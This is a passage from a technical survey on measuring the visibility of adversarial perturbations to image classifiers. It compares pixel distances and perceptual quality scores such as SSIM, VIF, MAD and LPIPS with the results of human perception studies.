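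**Value range.** *Defensive Quantization* (2019) gives the common attack limit as 8, for colours from 0 to 255. Other papers write the same limit as 8/255 or 0.031. Bonnet and colleagues' average distance of 84 is 0.33 on the 0-to-1 scale, close to the 0.32 in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, although the unconverted numbers differ by a factor of about 260. Bonnet and colleagues also note that some networks take values from −1 to 1 or from −3 to 3, sometimes with a different scaling for each colour channel, so converting such distances requires the exact scaling. One of the attack limits that Fezza and colleagues list is 3, which had no effect if their values ranged from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1, because it is wider than either range.

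A related programming error is subtracting images while they are still stored as 8-bit numbers, which can't be negative, so 120 − 123 becomes 253 instead of −3. This can produce an L∞ distance near 255 for two almost identical images, though an edge that moves between the images can do the same. *AudioLift* (2026), on generating animated heads, avoids the error by converting the values to floating-point numbers first.

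**Image size.** L2 and PSNR can rank perturbations differently when image sizes differ. For the easiest wrong label, the attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* has an average L2 distance of 0.17 on images of 32 by 32 pixels and 0.32 on images of 299 by 299. Dividing by √n gives about 0.78 levels per value for the small images and 0.16 for the large ones. The PSNR is roughly 50 decibels for the small images and 64 for the large ones, so the large images have the smaller perturbation by PSNR despite their greater L2 distance.

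The paper makes a similar point about L0. Its attack changes an average of 48 pixels in the large images and 8.5 in the handwritten digits, but the large images have 114 times as many pixels. The paper also calls L2 a "root-mean-square" distance, although its formula doesn't divide by n. For the large images, using the description instead of the formula would give a number 518 times smaller.

**Resizing.** Enlarging an image by turning each pixel into a block of four doubles L2 but leaves L∞ and PSNR unchanged. Shrinking it by averaging each block of four pixels halves independent noise and leaves a quarter as many values, so L2 falls to a quarter and PSNR rises by 6 decibels. Averaging doesn't alter a uniform change in brightness, so in that case L2 only halves and PSNR stays the same. Shrinking a camera frame therefore reduces sensor noise more than it reduces flicker.

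Attacks usually alter the image at the network's input size, so the natural distance should come from that size too. Fezza and colleagues avoided the issue by cropping their photographs to 299 by 299 pixels instead of resizing them. If a paper gives both L2 and PSNR for one image pair on the 0-to-1 scale, a reader can recover the number of values it used:

n = L2² × 10^(PSNR/10).

An L2 distance of 16.2 and a PSNR of 30.1 dB imply roughly 268,000 values per image, which matches 299 × 299 × 3. A much larger result would suggest that the distance was measured on the original camera frame.

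**Pixels and channels.** *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes. The older JSMA attack counts each colour value separately. *Sparse-RS* (2020) warns that limits on pixels and limits on colour values are not directly comparable, and no single factor converts one into the other, because a changed pixel may have one, two or three changed values. Puccetti and colleagues describe L0 as a number of pixels but report 3,072 for 32 by 32 images, which have only 1,024 pixels, so they must have counted colour values.

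The average PSNR of a set of image pairs depends on whether you average the decibels or the squared errors. Suppose one pair has an MSE of 1 squared level and another has 100. Their PSNRs are 48.1 and 28.1 decibels, which average 38.1. Averaging the squared errors first gives an MSE of 50.5 and a PSNR of 31.1, which is 7 decibels lower. Averaging decibels never gives the lower result, and it fails if the two images in any pair are identical, because their PSNR is infinite.

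*AudioLift* averages the decibels of individual frames, while *Collaborative Texture Filtering* (2025) and *Quality assessment of the MPEG-4 scalable video CODEC* (2009) average the squared errors before taking the logarithm. If a paper also publishes its average L2 distance, readers can use it to work out which convention the paper followed. At 299 by 299 pixels, the two pairs above have L2 distances of 2.03 and 20.3, which average 11.2. Putting that average into the identity gives 33.3 decibels. A published PSNR above this value suggests that the paper averaged decibels, and one below it suggests that the paper averaged squared errors.

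PSNR can also vary with the treatment of colour. The MPEG-4 study notes that many researchers compute it on brightness alone, which misses colour changes that don't affect brightness. *Collaborative Texture Filtering* uses linear colour values, which are proportional to the amount of light, whereas ordinary image files store values on a curved scale. Neither kind of PSNR satisfies the identity if the L2 distance is computed from the stored red, green and blue values.

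## Computing perceptual quality scores

Two images can be the same L2 distance from a reference and look very different. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, altered a photograph of a boat in five ways, adjusting each alteration to give a mean squared error of 210 (a PSNR of 24.9 decibels). The uniformly brightened copy still shows nearly all the structure of the scene, while the blurred and heavily compressed copies have permanently lost some of it.

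Researchers developed full-reference scores to capture this difference. SSIM compares small patches, IFC and VIF estimate shared information, MAD estimates visible distortion, and CIEDE2000 measures colour differences. LPIPS, DISTS and TOPIQ compare the internal responses of a trained network.

### SSIM

Wang and colleagues based the structural similarity index, SSIM, on the idea that human vision has adapted to extract the structure of a scene. A change in lighting should then matter less than a change in the pattern of light and dark. For two matching patches x and y, let μx and μy be the mean brightnesses, σx and σy the standard deviations, and σxy the covariance, which is positive when the same pixels tend to be bright in both patches. SSIM has three parts:

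- luminance: l = (2μxμy + C1) / (μx² + μy² + C1)
- contrast: c = (2σxσy + C2) / (σx² + σy² + C2)
- structure: s = (σxy + C2/2) / (σxσy + C2/2)

Their product simplifies to

SSIM = (2μxμy + C1)(2σxy + C2) / ((μx² + μy² + C1)(σx² + σy² + C2)).

The constants C1 and C2 keep the fractions stable when a patch is very dark or very plain. C1 is (0.01R)² and C2 is (0.03R)², where R is the range of pixel values. On the 0-to-255 scale, they are about 6.5 and 58.5. Wang and colleagues call the factors 0.01 and 0.03 somewhat arbitrary, but found that changing them made little difference.

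A patch of four pixels with the values 90, 90, 110 and 110 has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Brightening every pixel by 10 levels produces a copy at an L2 distance of 20 from the original, and so does adding noise that alternately raises and lowers the pixels by 10 levels.

| Change | New values | l | c | s | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift | 100, 100, 120, 120 | 0.995 | 1 | 1 | 0.995 |
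| Noise | 100, 80, 120, 100 | 1 | 0.952 | 0.757 | 0.721 |

The shift changes only the mean, and 10 levels is a small change from 100. The noise does not change the mean, but it raises the standard deviation to 14.1 and weakens the match between the patterns.

The same noise also lowers SSIM more in a flat patch than in a detailed one. The SSIM is 0.37 if all four original pixels are 100, but 0.98 if they are 50, 50, 150 and 150. This roughly reproduces masking, a property of human vision in which strong detail makes noise harder to see.

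To score a whole image, Wang and colleagues move a centre-weighted window of 11 by 11 pixels across it one pixel at a time and average the scores from all positions. The average is 1 only if the two images are identical, and it can approach −1 if light and dark are reversed. Swapping the images doesn't change the score.

The five boat images, all with the same squared error, have SSIM scores of 0.990 for the brightness shift, 0.917 for stretched contrast, 0.775 for scattered black and white pixels, 0.705 for blur and 0.695 for JPEG compression. Wang and colleagues also started from a noisy image with a mean squared error of 2,500 and an SSIM of 0.30. Holding the error constant, they searched for the images with the highest and lowest SSIM, and reached 0.93 and −0.54.

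SSIM has its own noise floor. Suppose two frames of a blank wall contain independent noise with a standard deviation of σ levels. The means match and the covariance is close to zero, so SSIM is about

58.5 / (2σ² + 58.5).

The score is 0.97 for σ = 1 and 0.88 for σ = 2. A textured picture scores higher with the same noise, so the correctly classified control frames must show the same scene as the failing ones. An attack that randomly raises or lowers each pixel value on the wall by 8 levels would score about 0.49 when σ = 1.

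A wrong value range can make SSIM useless. If a program assumes that values run from 0 to 255 but receives values from 0 to 1, the constants in the formula dominate the result and even unrelated photographs score close to 1. Scores also depend on resolution. Wang and colleagues averaged each 2 by 2 block of pixels before scoring their compressed photographs, which lowers the resolution and removes some noise. To account for the effect of resolution, a later version, MS-SSIM, combines scores from several resolutions.

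SSIM usually compares brightness alone. Some programs compute it for each colour channel and combine the results, but Di Marino, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2026) point out in *A new Image Similarity Metric* that this still leaves out much of the colour information.

SSIM also compares patches at the same position in both images, which makes it a poor measure of movement. If the one-pixel black and white stripes from the first section move sideways by one pixel, the covariance changes sign and SSIM falls to about −0.996, almost the lowest possible score.

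### IFC and VIF

*An Information Fidelity Criterion for Image Quality Assessment Using Natural Scene Statistics* (Sheikh, Bovik and de Veciana, 2004) introduced the information fidelity criterion (IFC), which treats a loss of quality as a loss of information about the reference image. Information here is Shannon information, the amount, in bits, by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Calculating it requires a statistical model of what photographs normally contain.

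The calculation first splits the image into wavelet coefficients, which record how strongly brightness varies at a given place, scale and direction. It models these coefficients with a Gaussian scale mixture, which *Natural Scene Statistics and Visual Information Fidelity* explains in detail. In this model, each coefficient follows a bell curve that is wide near edges and in strong texture, and narrow in smooth areas.

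The distortion gets a simple model too. It multiplies each coefficient by a factor g, which is below 1 for blur, and adds noise with variance V. If the original coefficient has variance S, the second image shares

½ log₂(1 + g²S / V) bits

with the reference. IFC adds up these amounts. A score of 0 means that the second image reveals nothing about the reference, and there is no upper limit, because the shared information grows as V shrinks. For identical images it is infinite, so a program needs some safeguard against dividing by zero. Programs may also report a total or an average, which makes raw IFC values hard to compare between papers. Pedraza and colleagues report values between 0.13 and 0.86, and it is safest to compare these only with each other.

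Visual information fidelity, VIF, removes the problem at the top of the scale. Sheikh and Bovik (2004) describe the idea as measuring the shared information relative to the information in the reference itself. VIF adds a small amount of noise, with variance N, to both images to represent the limited precision of human vision. As *Image Information and Visual Quality* puts it, the score then compares the information that the brain could ideally extract from each image:

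VIF = sum of log₂(1 + g²S / (V + N)) / sum of log₂(1 + S / N).

With S = 15 and N = 1, a viewer could extract 2 bits from a coefficient of the reference. The table shows how different distortions affect that coefficient.

| Distortion | Shared information in IFC | VIF |
|---|---|---|
| Noise with V = 4 | 1.12 bits | 0.50 |
| Noise with V = 0.01 | 5.28 bits | 0.997 |
| Half the contrast, no noise | No limit | 0.56 |
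| 1.5 times the contrast, no noise | No limit | 1.28 |

VIF is 0 when the test image retains no information from the reference and 1 when the two images are identical, but a noise-free increase in contrast can raise it above 1. A uniform change in brightness does not affect it, because wavelet coefficients record only variation. The denominator is computed from the reference, so swapping the two images changes the score.

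Sensor noise lowers VIF more than SSIM. In a blank part of a camera frame, nearly all the variation is noise, which VIF counts as information in the reference. The next frame has different noise and contains almost none of that information. VIF for the blank area is therefore close to zero, while SSIM is about 0.97 for noise with a standard deviation of 1 level. In one pen recording, Pedraza and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.96 between frames but a VIF of 0.68, which fits this explanation.

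An attacked copy keeps the noise of its reference and loses very little information in blank areas. Using the average of several frames as the reference reduces the imbalance, as it does with L2. Di Marino and colleagues add that VIF doesn't distinguish well between distortions in different parts of the image.

### MAD

Larson and Chandler (2010), in *Most apparent distortion*, argue that people judge image quality by searching for flaws when distortion is barely visible, and by trying to make out the content despite the distortion when it is obvious. Their metric, MAD, uses only brightness and has a stage for each case, then blends the two results.

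The detection stage estimates which errors are visible. It first converts pixel values into the light that a typical display would emit, then takes a cube root to approximate perceived lightness. Next it filters the images to account for how the eye's sensitivity differs between coarse and fine patterns. This sensitivity depends on how large a pattern appears to the viewer, so the program has to assume a viewing distance.

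The stage then divides the image into overlapping blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. For each block, C_err is the standard deviation of the error divided by the mean lightness of the reference. C_org is the reference's own contrast, taken from the plainest quarter of the block. The visibility of the error is

- ln C_err − ln C_org, if C_err is greater than C_org and both exceed 0.0067;
- ln C_err + 5, if only C_err exceeds 0.0067;
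- 0 in all other cases.

For example, an error with a contrast of 0.1 has a visibility of 2.7 in a plain block, 0.69 in a block with a contrast of 0.05, and 0 in a block with a contrast of 0.2. The stage multiplies the visibility in each block by the block's mean squared error. The root mean square of these products over all blocks is d_detect.

The appearance stage compares texture by filtering each image at five scales and in four directions, which gives 20 filtered versions. In each block, it compares the standard deviation, skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are) of the filtered values. The weights on these differences rise from 0.5 at the finest scale to 6 at the coarsest, so fine noise counts for much less than a change in larger patterns. The score d_appear is the root mean square of the blocks' weighted differences.

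The final score is

MAD = d_detect^α × d_appear^(1 − α), where α = 1 / (1 + 0.467 × d_detect^0.130).

The score runs from 0 upwards, and lower values mean more similar images. Larson and Chandler found these constants by fitting the score to a small collection of rated images. The balance between the stages shifts very gradually as d_detect increases. The weight α is 0.84 when d_detect is 0.001, 0.68 at 1, and 0.54 at 100.

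Under this formula, MAD can be exactly 0 for images that differ. If no block has a visible error, d_detect is 0, which makes α equal to 1. The appearance score is then raised to the power of 0, which gives 1 whatever the score is. MAD is therefore 0 to the power of 1, or 0.

On a uniform grey of level 128, the conversion to lightness turns noise with a standard deviation of σ levels into a contrast of about 0.0057σ, so the noise passes the threshold of 0.0067 only if σ is greater than about 1.2 levels. At level 64, σ must be greater than about 0.6 levels. The filter for fine patterns can only raise these limits, and the method ignores all errors in blocks darker than about level 14.

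Pedraza and colleagues report a MAD of 0.00 for their Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool images of the pen, which have an L2 distance of about 0.69 on the 0-to-1 scale. That distance corresponds to a typical change of a third of a level per value, so a score of zero is unsurprising. A zero means that MAD predicts an invisible change, but it can't show which of two invisible changes is smaller. Comparing them requires L2 or another score that still varies for very small changes.

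### CIEDE2000

An attack can recolour an image while keeping its brightness almost the same, and a score that uses only brightness will then barely change. CIEDE2000 is a standard formula for the perceived difference between two colours. It uses CIELAB, a colour system with one axis for lightness, one from green to red, and one from blue to yellow. The formula separates the difference between two colours into lightness (ΔL), colourfulness (ΔC) and hue (ΔH):

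ΔE = √[(ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R_T(ΔC/S_C)(ΔH/S_H)].

The S terms adjust for the eye's varying sensitivity, and the R_T correction matters mainly for blues. S_C, for example, is 1 for greys and grows by 0.045 for each unit of colourfulness. For a vivid red with a colourfulness of 60, S_C is 3.7, so a change in colourfulness counts about a quarter as much as it would in a grey.

According to Rony and colleagues, a colour difference below 1 is generally imperceptible, one between 1 and 2 is visible on close examination, and one between 2 and 10 is visible at a glance. Above 10, the two are different colours. Raising a grey pixel from level 128 to 129 gives a difference of about 0.4, and raising it to 136 gives about 2.9.

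These bands apply to two single colours. Comparing two images also requires combining the differences of all their pixels, and Rony and colleagues report such an accumulated value. The result depends greatly on the pooling method. If each of the 89,401 pixels in a 299 by 299 image differs by 1, the average is 1, the square root of the summed squares is 299, and the plain sum is 89,401. A pooled score of 299 can therefore describe an image in which no single pixel changes noticeably.

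Like the Lp distances, CIEDE2000 ignores how pixels are arranged. Alternately raising and lowering neighbouring grey pixels by 8 levels gives about the same score as raising them all by 8, but at a normal viewing distance the eye averages out much of the fine alternating pattern.

### LPIPS, DISTS and TOPIQ

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) uses a neural network, rather than rules specified by hand, to determine which differences between two images matter. It passes both images through a network already trained to classify photographs, such as AlexNet or VGG. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called features, for each position in the image. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and later ones to larger patterns.

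LPIPS scales each list of features to the same length and subtracts the second image's list from the reference's. It squares the differences, multiplies each by a weight for that feature, and adds them up. It then averages over positions and sums over layers:

LPIPS = sum over layers of the average over positions of Σ w_i (f_i − f_i′)².

Here f_i is a feature of the reference image, f_i′ is the same feature of the second image, and w_i is the feature's weight. The score is 0 for identical images and grows as the features diverge.

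The weights are fitted to human choices. Viewers see a reference image with two altered versions and pick the one that looks closer to it. Seidler, Campbell and Simpson (2025) use the same set-up for their own score in *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)*. In their method, the second version's similarity score is subtracted from the first's, and the difference is converted into a predicted probability that a viewer will choose the first version. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and the probability approaches 100% or 0% as the difference grows in either direction. If four out of five viewers chose the first version, the best prediction is 80%, which requires a difference of about 1.4. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions match the viewers' choices as closely as possible over thousands of comparisons.

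Because these comparisons establish only which of two images looks closer, and not whether anyone would notice the change, no particular LPIPS value marks the threshold of visibility. The values also depend on the network, so a paper should name the one it uses, as Rony and colleagues do in specifying AlexNet.

The weights only change how much the network's existing features count, so they can't correct every weakness of the network. If the network produces the same features for two visibly different images, LPIPS is 0 whatever the weights are. Seidler and colleagues warn that training makes a classifier insensitive to many changes that don't affect the label, including some changes in position or texture, and that nobody knows exactly which. This insensitivity can help when an object moves slightly, since a viewer may not care about the movement either.

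The opposite problem arises when a tiny change has a large effect on the features. Suppose a feature adds 50 pixel values and subtracts 50 others. Noise that randomly moves each value up or down by 1 level typically changes the feature by about 10, because most of the changes cancel. An attacker can choose the directions so that all the changes add up, which moves the feature by 100. Both perturbations have an L2 distance of 10 levels and an L∞ distance of 1, but the squared difference in the feature is about 100 times larger for the attack.

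LPIPS may give an optimised perturbation a much higher score than sensor noise of the same size, even if both are invisible. The difference depends on whether an attack on one classifier also affects the features of the network inside LPIPS. Experimenters should at least avoid building LPIPS on the classifier under attack, since the score would partly measure the attack's success. An attacker can also target LPIPS itself.

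DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) also uses network features, but treats texture separately. A feature map contains one feature's values at all positions in the image. For each map, DISTS compares the two images' averages, which represent texture, using a formula like SSIM's luminance part. It then compares their patterns using a formula like SSIM's contrast and structure parts combined. It subtracts the weighted total from 1, so identical images score 0. A map's average doesn't depend on where the feature occurs, so one patch of grass can replace a similar patch with little effect on the texture part, even though every blade is in a different place. Di Marino and colleagues say treating texture separately makes DISTS more consistent with human perception than LPIPS and more stable across types of distortion.

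TOPIQ is a top-down network, which Di Marino and colleagues describe as starting with the meaning of the image and ending with an evaluation of local distortions. It predicts a quality rating, so higher values are better, unlike in LPIPS and DISTS. TOPIQ has no short formula because the calculation is spread across the weights of the whole network. It also has a version that needs no reference image, so a paper that reports a TOPIQ score should specify which version it used.

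Some newer scores don't use features from a classifier. Seidler and colleagues trained a network to predict, for each reference image, the range of small shifts, rotations and colour changes that people would hardly notice. Their score, SUSS, is high if the second image falls within this range. They trained the network on 25 altered copies of each ImageNet training image, with changes up to roughly the threshold of visibility. The network predicts which differences between pixels tend to occur together, so a user can display the differences that contributed to the score.

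Di Marino and colleagues compute their score, EDOKS, without a trained network. It describes the texture of small patches with 24 filters and calculates how much work it would take to turn one image's collection of textures into the other's. A second part compares colours. They report that EDOKS does better than other hand-designed scores, especially when shapes are distorted, but acknowledge that scores based on deep networks can be extremely accurate.

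### Current benchmarks

No score clearly leads for the faint differences that matter most here. Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2026), in *JPEG AIC2026*, compressed 70 pictures with conventional and learned methods, producing 9,618 distorted images. Each combination of picture and method has 20 levels of distortion, from about 0.2 to 4 just-noticeable differences. One just-noticeable difference is commonly defined as the lowest level of distortion that an observer has a 50% chance of perceiving.

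Jenadeleh and colleagues applied 24 conventional and 12 learned quality scores to these images. The scores disagreed substantially, particularly about images from learned compression methods, and they disagreed more when the levels were closer together. They also cite earlier studies in which scores that matched human ratings of coarse distortions did poorly on subtle ones.

The collection doesn't yet include human ratings, so it shows that the scores conflict but not which are right. Jenadeleh and colleagues also used one of the scores, ColorVideoVDP, to space the levels of distortion, so it would be awkward to use that spacing as evidence for ColorVideoVDP. The JPEG committee plans to specify benchmark collections and quality scores for this range in a future part of its standard.

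Compression distorts all of these images, and an optimised perturbation may behave differently from compression. A comparison of natural and crafted errors should therefore include scores that work in different ways, such as VIF, MAD and DISTS, instead of relying on the metric that performs best on a general benchmark.

### Ranges and directions

Tables that mix scores with opposite directions are easy to misread. Higher PSNR values mean more similar images, but the notes under the results of Pedraza and colleagues list PSNR with L2 and MAD as a measure for which lower values do. Their numbers are consistent with the correct direction, since the images with the lowest L2 have the highest PSNR or very close to it.

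The experimenter should also check which distance or score the attack minimised. Researchers have built attacks that minimise SSIM-based distances, CIEDE2000 or LPIPS, and the algorithm of Rony and colleagues can minimise any of the three. Such an attack has an advantage over camera noise on the score it minimises, so the comparison needs at least one score that the attack did not use.

| Score | Range | More similar images score | Responds mainly to | Best suited to |
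|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | −1 to 1 | Higher | Local pattern and contrast | Sensor noise and optimised noise in the same scene |
| IFC | 0 upwards | Higher | Noise and lost detail | Sensor noise, but not nearly identical images |
| VIF | 0 upwards, with 1 for identical images | Closer to 1 | Noise, blur and contrast | Sensor noise, with a low-noise reference |
| MAD | 0 upwards | Lower | Visible errors and changes in texture | Estimating whether sensor noise or optimised noise is visible |
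| CIEDE2000 | 0 upwards, on a scale that depends on pooling | Lower | The colour and lightness of each pixel | Recolouring |
| LPIPS | 0 upwards | Lower | Features of an image classifier | Small geometric changes; optimised noise only alongside another score |
| DISTS | 0 to about 1 | Lower | Texture and structure in network features | Geometric changes, especially in textured areas |
| TOPIQ | About 0 to 1 | Higher | Predicted overall quality | Clearly visible sensor noise |

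## Checking the scores against human observers

Every score in the previous section is a prediction about what people see, so an experimenter can test it against human judgments. The experimenter shows altered images to a group of observers, averages their answers for each image, and checks whether the score ranks the images in the same order. The result depends heavily on what the observers see and what they have to decide.

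### How a check works

In a side-by-side test, observers see the original next to the altered copy and rate how visible the difference is. An image's mean opinion score is the average of these ratings. In a single-image test, observers see one picture at a time and judge whether it looks modified, often without ever seeing the original. In two less common designs, observers either increase a change until they notice it or pick the images in a group that look closest to the original.

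Rank correlation measures how well a score's order agrees with the observers' order. Sort the n images once by score and once by mean rating, and let d be the difference between an image's two positions. If there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

For example, if a score ranks five images correctly except for swapping the second and third, the sum of d² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed. Distances rise as ratings fall, which makes the correlation negative, so researchers usually drop the minus sign or flip the scale.

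Only the order counts, so a high rank correlation doesn't show at what value a change becomes visible.

### Optimised noise beside the original

Fezza and colleagues chose 12 ImageNet photographs and ran six attacks on each: FGSM, its relatives BIM and MIM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. Each attack had five settings, which gave 360 altered images. They chose the settings to range from invisible changes to severe damage. The FGSM limit, for instance, ran from 0.002 to 0.4.

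Eighteen non-experts rated the images in a laboratory with controlled lighting, sitting about seven picture heights from the screen. They knew the original was always on the left. The scale ran from 5 (imperceptible) through 4 (perceptible but not annoying) down to 1 (very annoying). The ratings covered this scale fairly evenly, except for a cluster between 4.5 and 5. That cluster came mainly from DeepFool, because its changes were often undetectable.

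The table gives the results for the main measures. The typical error is the root mean square difference between the observers' mean ratings and the ratings that a fitted curve predicts from the score.

| Measure | Rank correlation | Linear correlation | Typical error, in grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.28 |
| PSNR | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.36 |
| L2 | 0.958 | 0.914 | 0.53 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.936 | 0.42 |
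| VIF | 0.932 | 0.925 | 0.50 |
| L0 | 0.915 | 0.885 | 0.61 |
| IFC | 0.914 | 0.922 | 0.51 |
| L∞ | 0.645 | 0.517 | 1.12 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that Lp norms are unsuitable for measuring how visible an adversarial perturbation is, and that full-reference scores should replace them. The table supports this for L∞, whose typical error is more than a full grade, but not for L2. L2 has the same rank correlation as PSNR and a higher one than 13 of the 15 full-reference scores in the study, including SSIM. These rankings give no reason to replace L2 with SSIM, but they don't show that L2 is better in general either, because the gap between the two is small and all the images come from 12 photographs.

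L2 does worse on linear correlation, though it still beats seven of the 15 scores. Taking its logarithm, as PSNR does, largely removes this weakness.

### Changes that people only just notice

A distance can rank different amounts of noise correctly but fail to compare noise with another kind of change. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* If a distance matched human perception, every change to a photograph would become noticeable at the same distance from the original.

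The experiment used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each changed in ten ways. Two of the changes were patterns found by FGSM and PGD. The other eight moved chosen pixel values towards the middle of the range, affecting anything from a single value to the whole image. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change step by step, and submitted the image when they first saw a difference from the original. They could step back to see the original again.

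Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people online and kept 42. They excluded the other 26 for failing at least one of four attention checks, in which an obvious change appeared at step 20 and an attentive person would have stopped within two steps of it.

The distances at which people noticed changes were far from equal. The table shows median values on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Photograph and distance | One change | Another change |
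|---|---|---|
| Panda, L1 | 1,068,581 for the FGSM pattern | 8,928 for 96 scattered pixels |
| Macaw, L2 | 1,049 for the PGD pattern | 4,402 for a change to every value |
| Cat, L∞ | 35 for a box of 8 by 12 pixels | 12 for a box of 101 by 101 pixels |

For the macaw, PGD typically changed each value by about 2 levels, compared with 8.5 levels when every value moved towards the middle. Moving every value towards the middle mainly lowers the contrast of the whole picture, which is evidently much harder to notice than a noisy pattern.

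These results rule out L1, L2 and L∞ as exact measures of visibility, but some other value of p might still work. Sen and colleagues therefore altered 288 red values in the cat photograph by the same amount a, either at random places or around the eyes. The Lp distance is a × 288^(1/p) in both cases, so if any Lp distance measured visibility exactly, people would notice both changes at the same a. The median a at which people noticed the change was 62 for the random places and 37 for the eyes, a difference that no Lp distance can account for.

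In the panda photograph, people noticed a change to a central box of 101 by 101 pixels at a median of 6 levels, but didn't notice a change to the whole image until a median of 9.5 levels. Sen and colleagues suggest that the edge of the box stood out against the black and white fur.

They also rejected SSIM, earth mover's distance, and the distance between the features that the two images produce in a neural network. The median feature distance for just-noticeable changes to the macaw was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for PGD. This comparison is unfair to network features because they came from Inception v3, the network PGD was attacking. The attack is designed to change that network's output, so it naturally moves the features a long way. The measure also differs from LPIPS because it uses only the network's last hidden layer.

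Of all the measures they tried, L3 came closest to being constant. The panda results show why a value of p between 2 and infinity might work best. People noticed FGSM when it had moved the values by about 4 levels on average, and the 96 scattered pixels when they had moved by 31 levels. If FGSM moved every value equally, the distances compare as follows:

- L1: FGSM is 120 times larger.
- L2: FGSM is about 4 times larger.
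- L3: FGSM is about 1.3 times larger (258 against 205).
- L∞: FGSM is about 8 times smaller.

L2 gives too little weight to a few strong changes, and L∞ gives them too much. The comparison between L3 and SSIM is less certain because Sen and colleagues put the measures on a common scale by dividing each one by its value for the original image and a completely black one. The spread of each measure therefore depends partly on that value.

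Sen and colleagues rejected a measure when their test found that just-noticeable changes of different kinds had different distributions of distances. A measure can fail this strict test and still rank a wide range of noise levels correctly, as L2 did for Fezza and colleagues.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter had studied the question a year earlier in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018). As Sen and colleagues describe the study, people sorted altered thumbnails of digits and everyday objects into categories, and could put two thumbnails in different categories even though both were the same L0, L2 or L∞ distance from the original. Equal distance therefore doesn't guarantee that the content stays equally recognizable. The result is weaker evidence about whether a change is visible, because people usually notice a change to a normal-sized photograph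 long before they mistake what it shows.

Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, guide the attack with a person's judgement instead of a distance metric. Their algorithm generates a batch of misclassified images, a person picks the ones that look closest to the original, and the algorithm uses those to generate the next batch. The method is reliable only if people agree on which images look closest, so Salamati and colleagues asked 20 students and researchers to pick the closest five from groups of up to 20 images. They report that the choices were consistent between people and could differ from the images closest in L1 distance.

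### With and without the original

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, asked people about the same attacks with and without the original image in view. They implemented 20 attacks, some in more than one version, on six image collections. Half were ordinary attacks on a finished classifier, and half were backdoor attacks, which tamper with a classifier so that it later responds to a planted trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image.

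Computer science students at three institutions filled in 1,526 questionnaires of about 20 items each. In the first version, they saw the original and the altered image together and said whether the two looked identical. The second version showed single images along with three clean examples from the same collection, and the third showed single images with nothing to compare them to. Each version included unaltered images to measure how often people raised a false alarm.

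| | Original beside it | Clean examples shown | Image alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images flagged | 75.9% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| Unaltered images flagged | 5.2% | 12.5% | 23.7% |

Liu and colleagues point out that people flagged more altered images when they had no clean examples than when they had three. They take this as evidence against the common belief that attacks more easily escape people who don't know the image collection. But the false alarms rose too. Suppose that people who see nothing wrong still flag an image at the false-alarm rate. The share of altered images that people really detected is then

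(flagged altered − flagged unaltered) / (1 − flagged unaltered),

which is about 57% with clean examples and 58% without. Nearly all of the increase can therefore come from greater suspicion rather than better detection.

Seeing the original helps observers most when an attack changes the whole image in a plausible way. People detected one such attack, which applies a photo filter, in 98.6% of side-by-side comparisons but in only 33% to 39% of cases without the original. Carlini-Wagner was the hardest attack to notice side by side, with a detection rate of 23.3%. The rate averaged 62.0% for ordinary attacks that spread noise over the image, most of which used the common limit of changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels. Liu and colleagues conclude that this limit is too high to keep changes unnoticed.

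They then compared each attack's detection rate with its average score on 24 measures. The table shows some of the rank correlations as absolute values. The last column leaves out patches, filters and other changes that aren't noise.

| Measure | Original beside it, all attacks | Image alone, all attacks | Image alone, noise attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| PSNR | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
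| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| VIF | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| L∞ | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

Removing the original image weakens every correlation in the middle column, although the attacks and the scores stay the same. Restricting the comparison to noise restores most of the agreement for every measure except L∞. VIF improves most, probably because this restriction excludes the patches. A small black-and-white square in a corner leaves most of the image unchanged, so VIF stays high (0.88 on average for one such attack), but almost anyone can see the square.

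L∞ fails among the noise attacks because it hardly varies between them. Most had the same limit on the largest change to any value, and L∞ is misleading for the exceptions. DeepFool's largest change was about twice that of FGSM, but its total change was less than a third as large. This probably also contributed to L∞'s poor result in the laboratory study.

### Attacks that recolour or regenerate the image

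Fazlija and colleagues ran the largest of these studies by number of ratings, using their SCOOTER framework. They tested six unrestricted attacks. Three of them change colours, and the other three rework the picture with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

A total of 346 online participants passed a colour-vision test, a practice task and several attention checks. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), for a total of 34,600 ratings. The pictures were assigned at random, so participants didn't necessarily see both versions of a photograph.

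Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether altered images received nearly the same average rating as real ones. This test requires evidence that the difference is small, whereas an ordinary significance test can miss a difference because there are too few ratings. They set the margin at 0.2 points, based on how much the average rating of real photographs varied between simulated groups of 50 participants.

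| Attack | Success rate | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Best correlation of any score | TOPIQ correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
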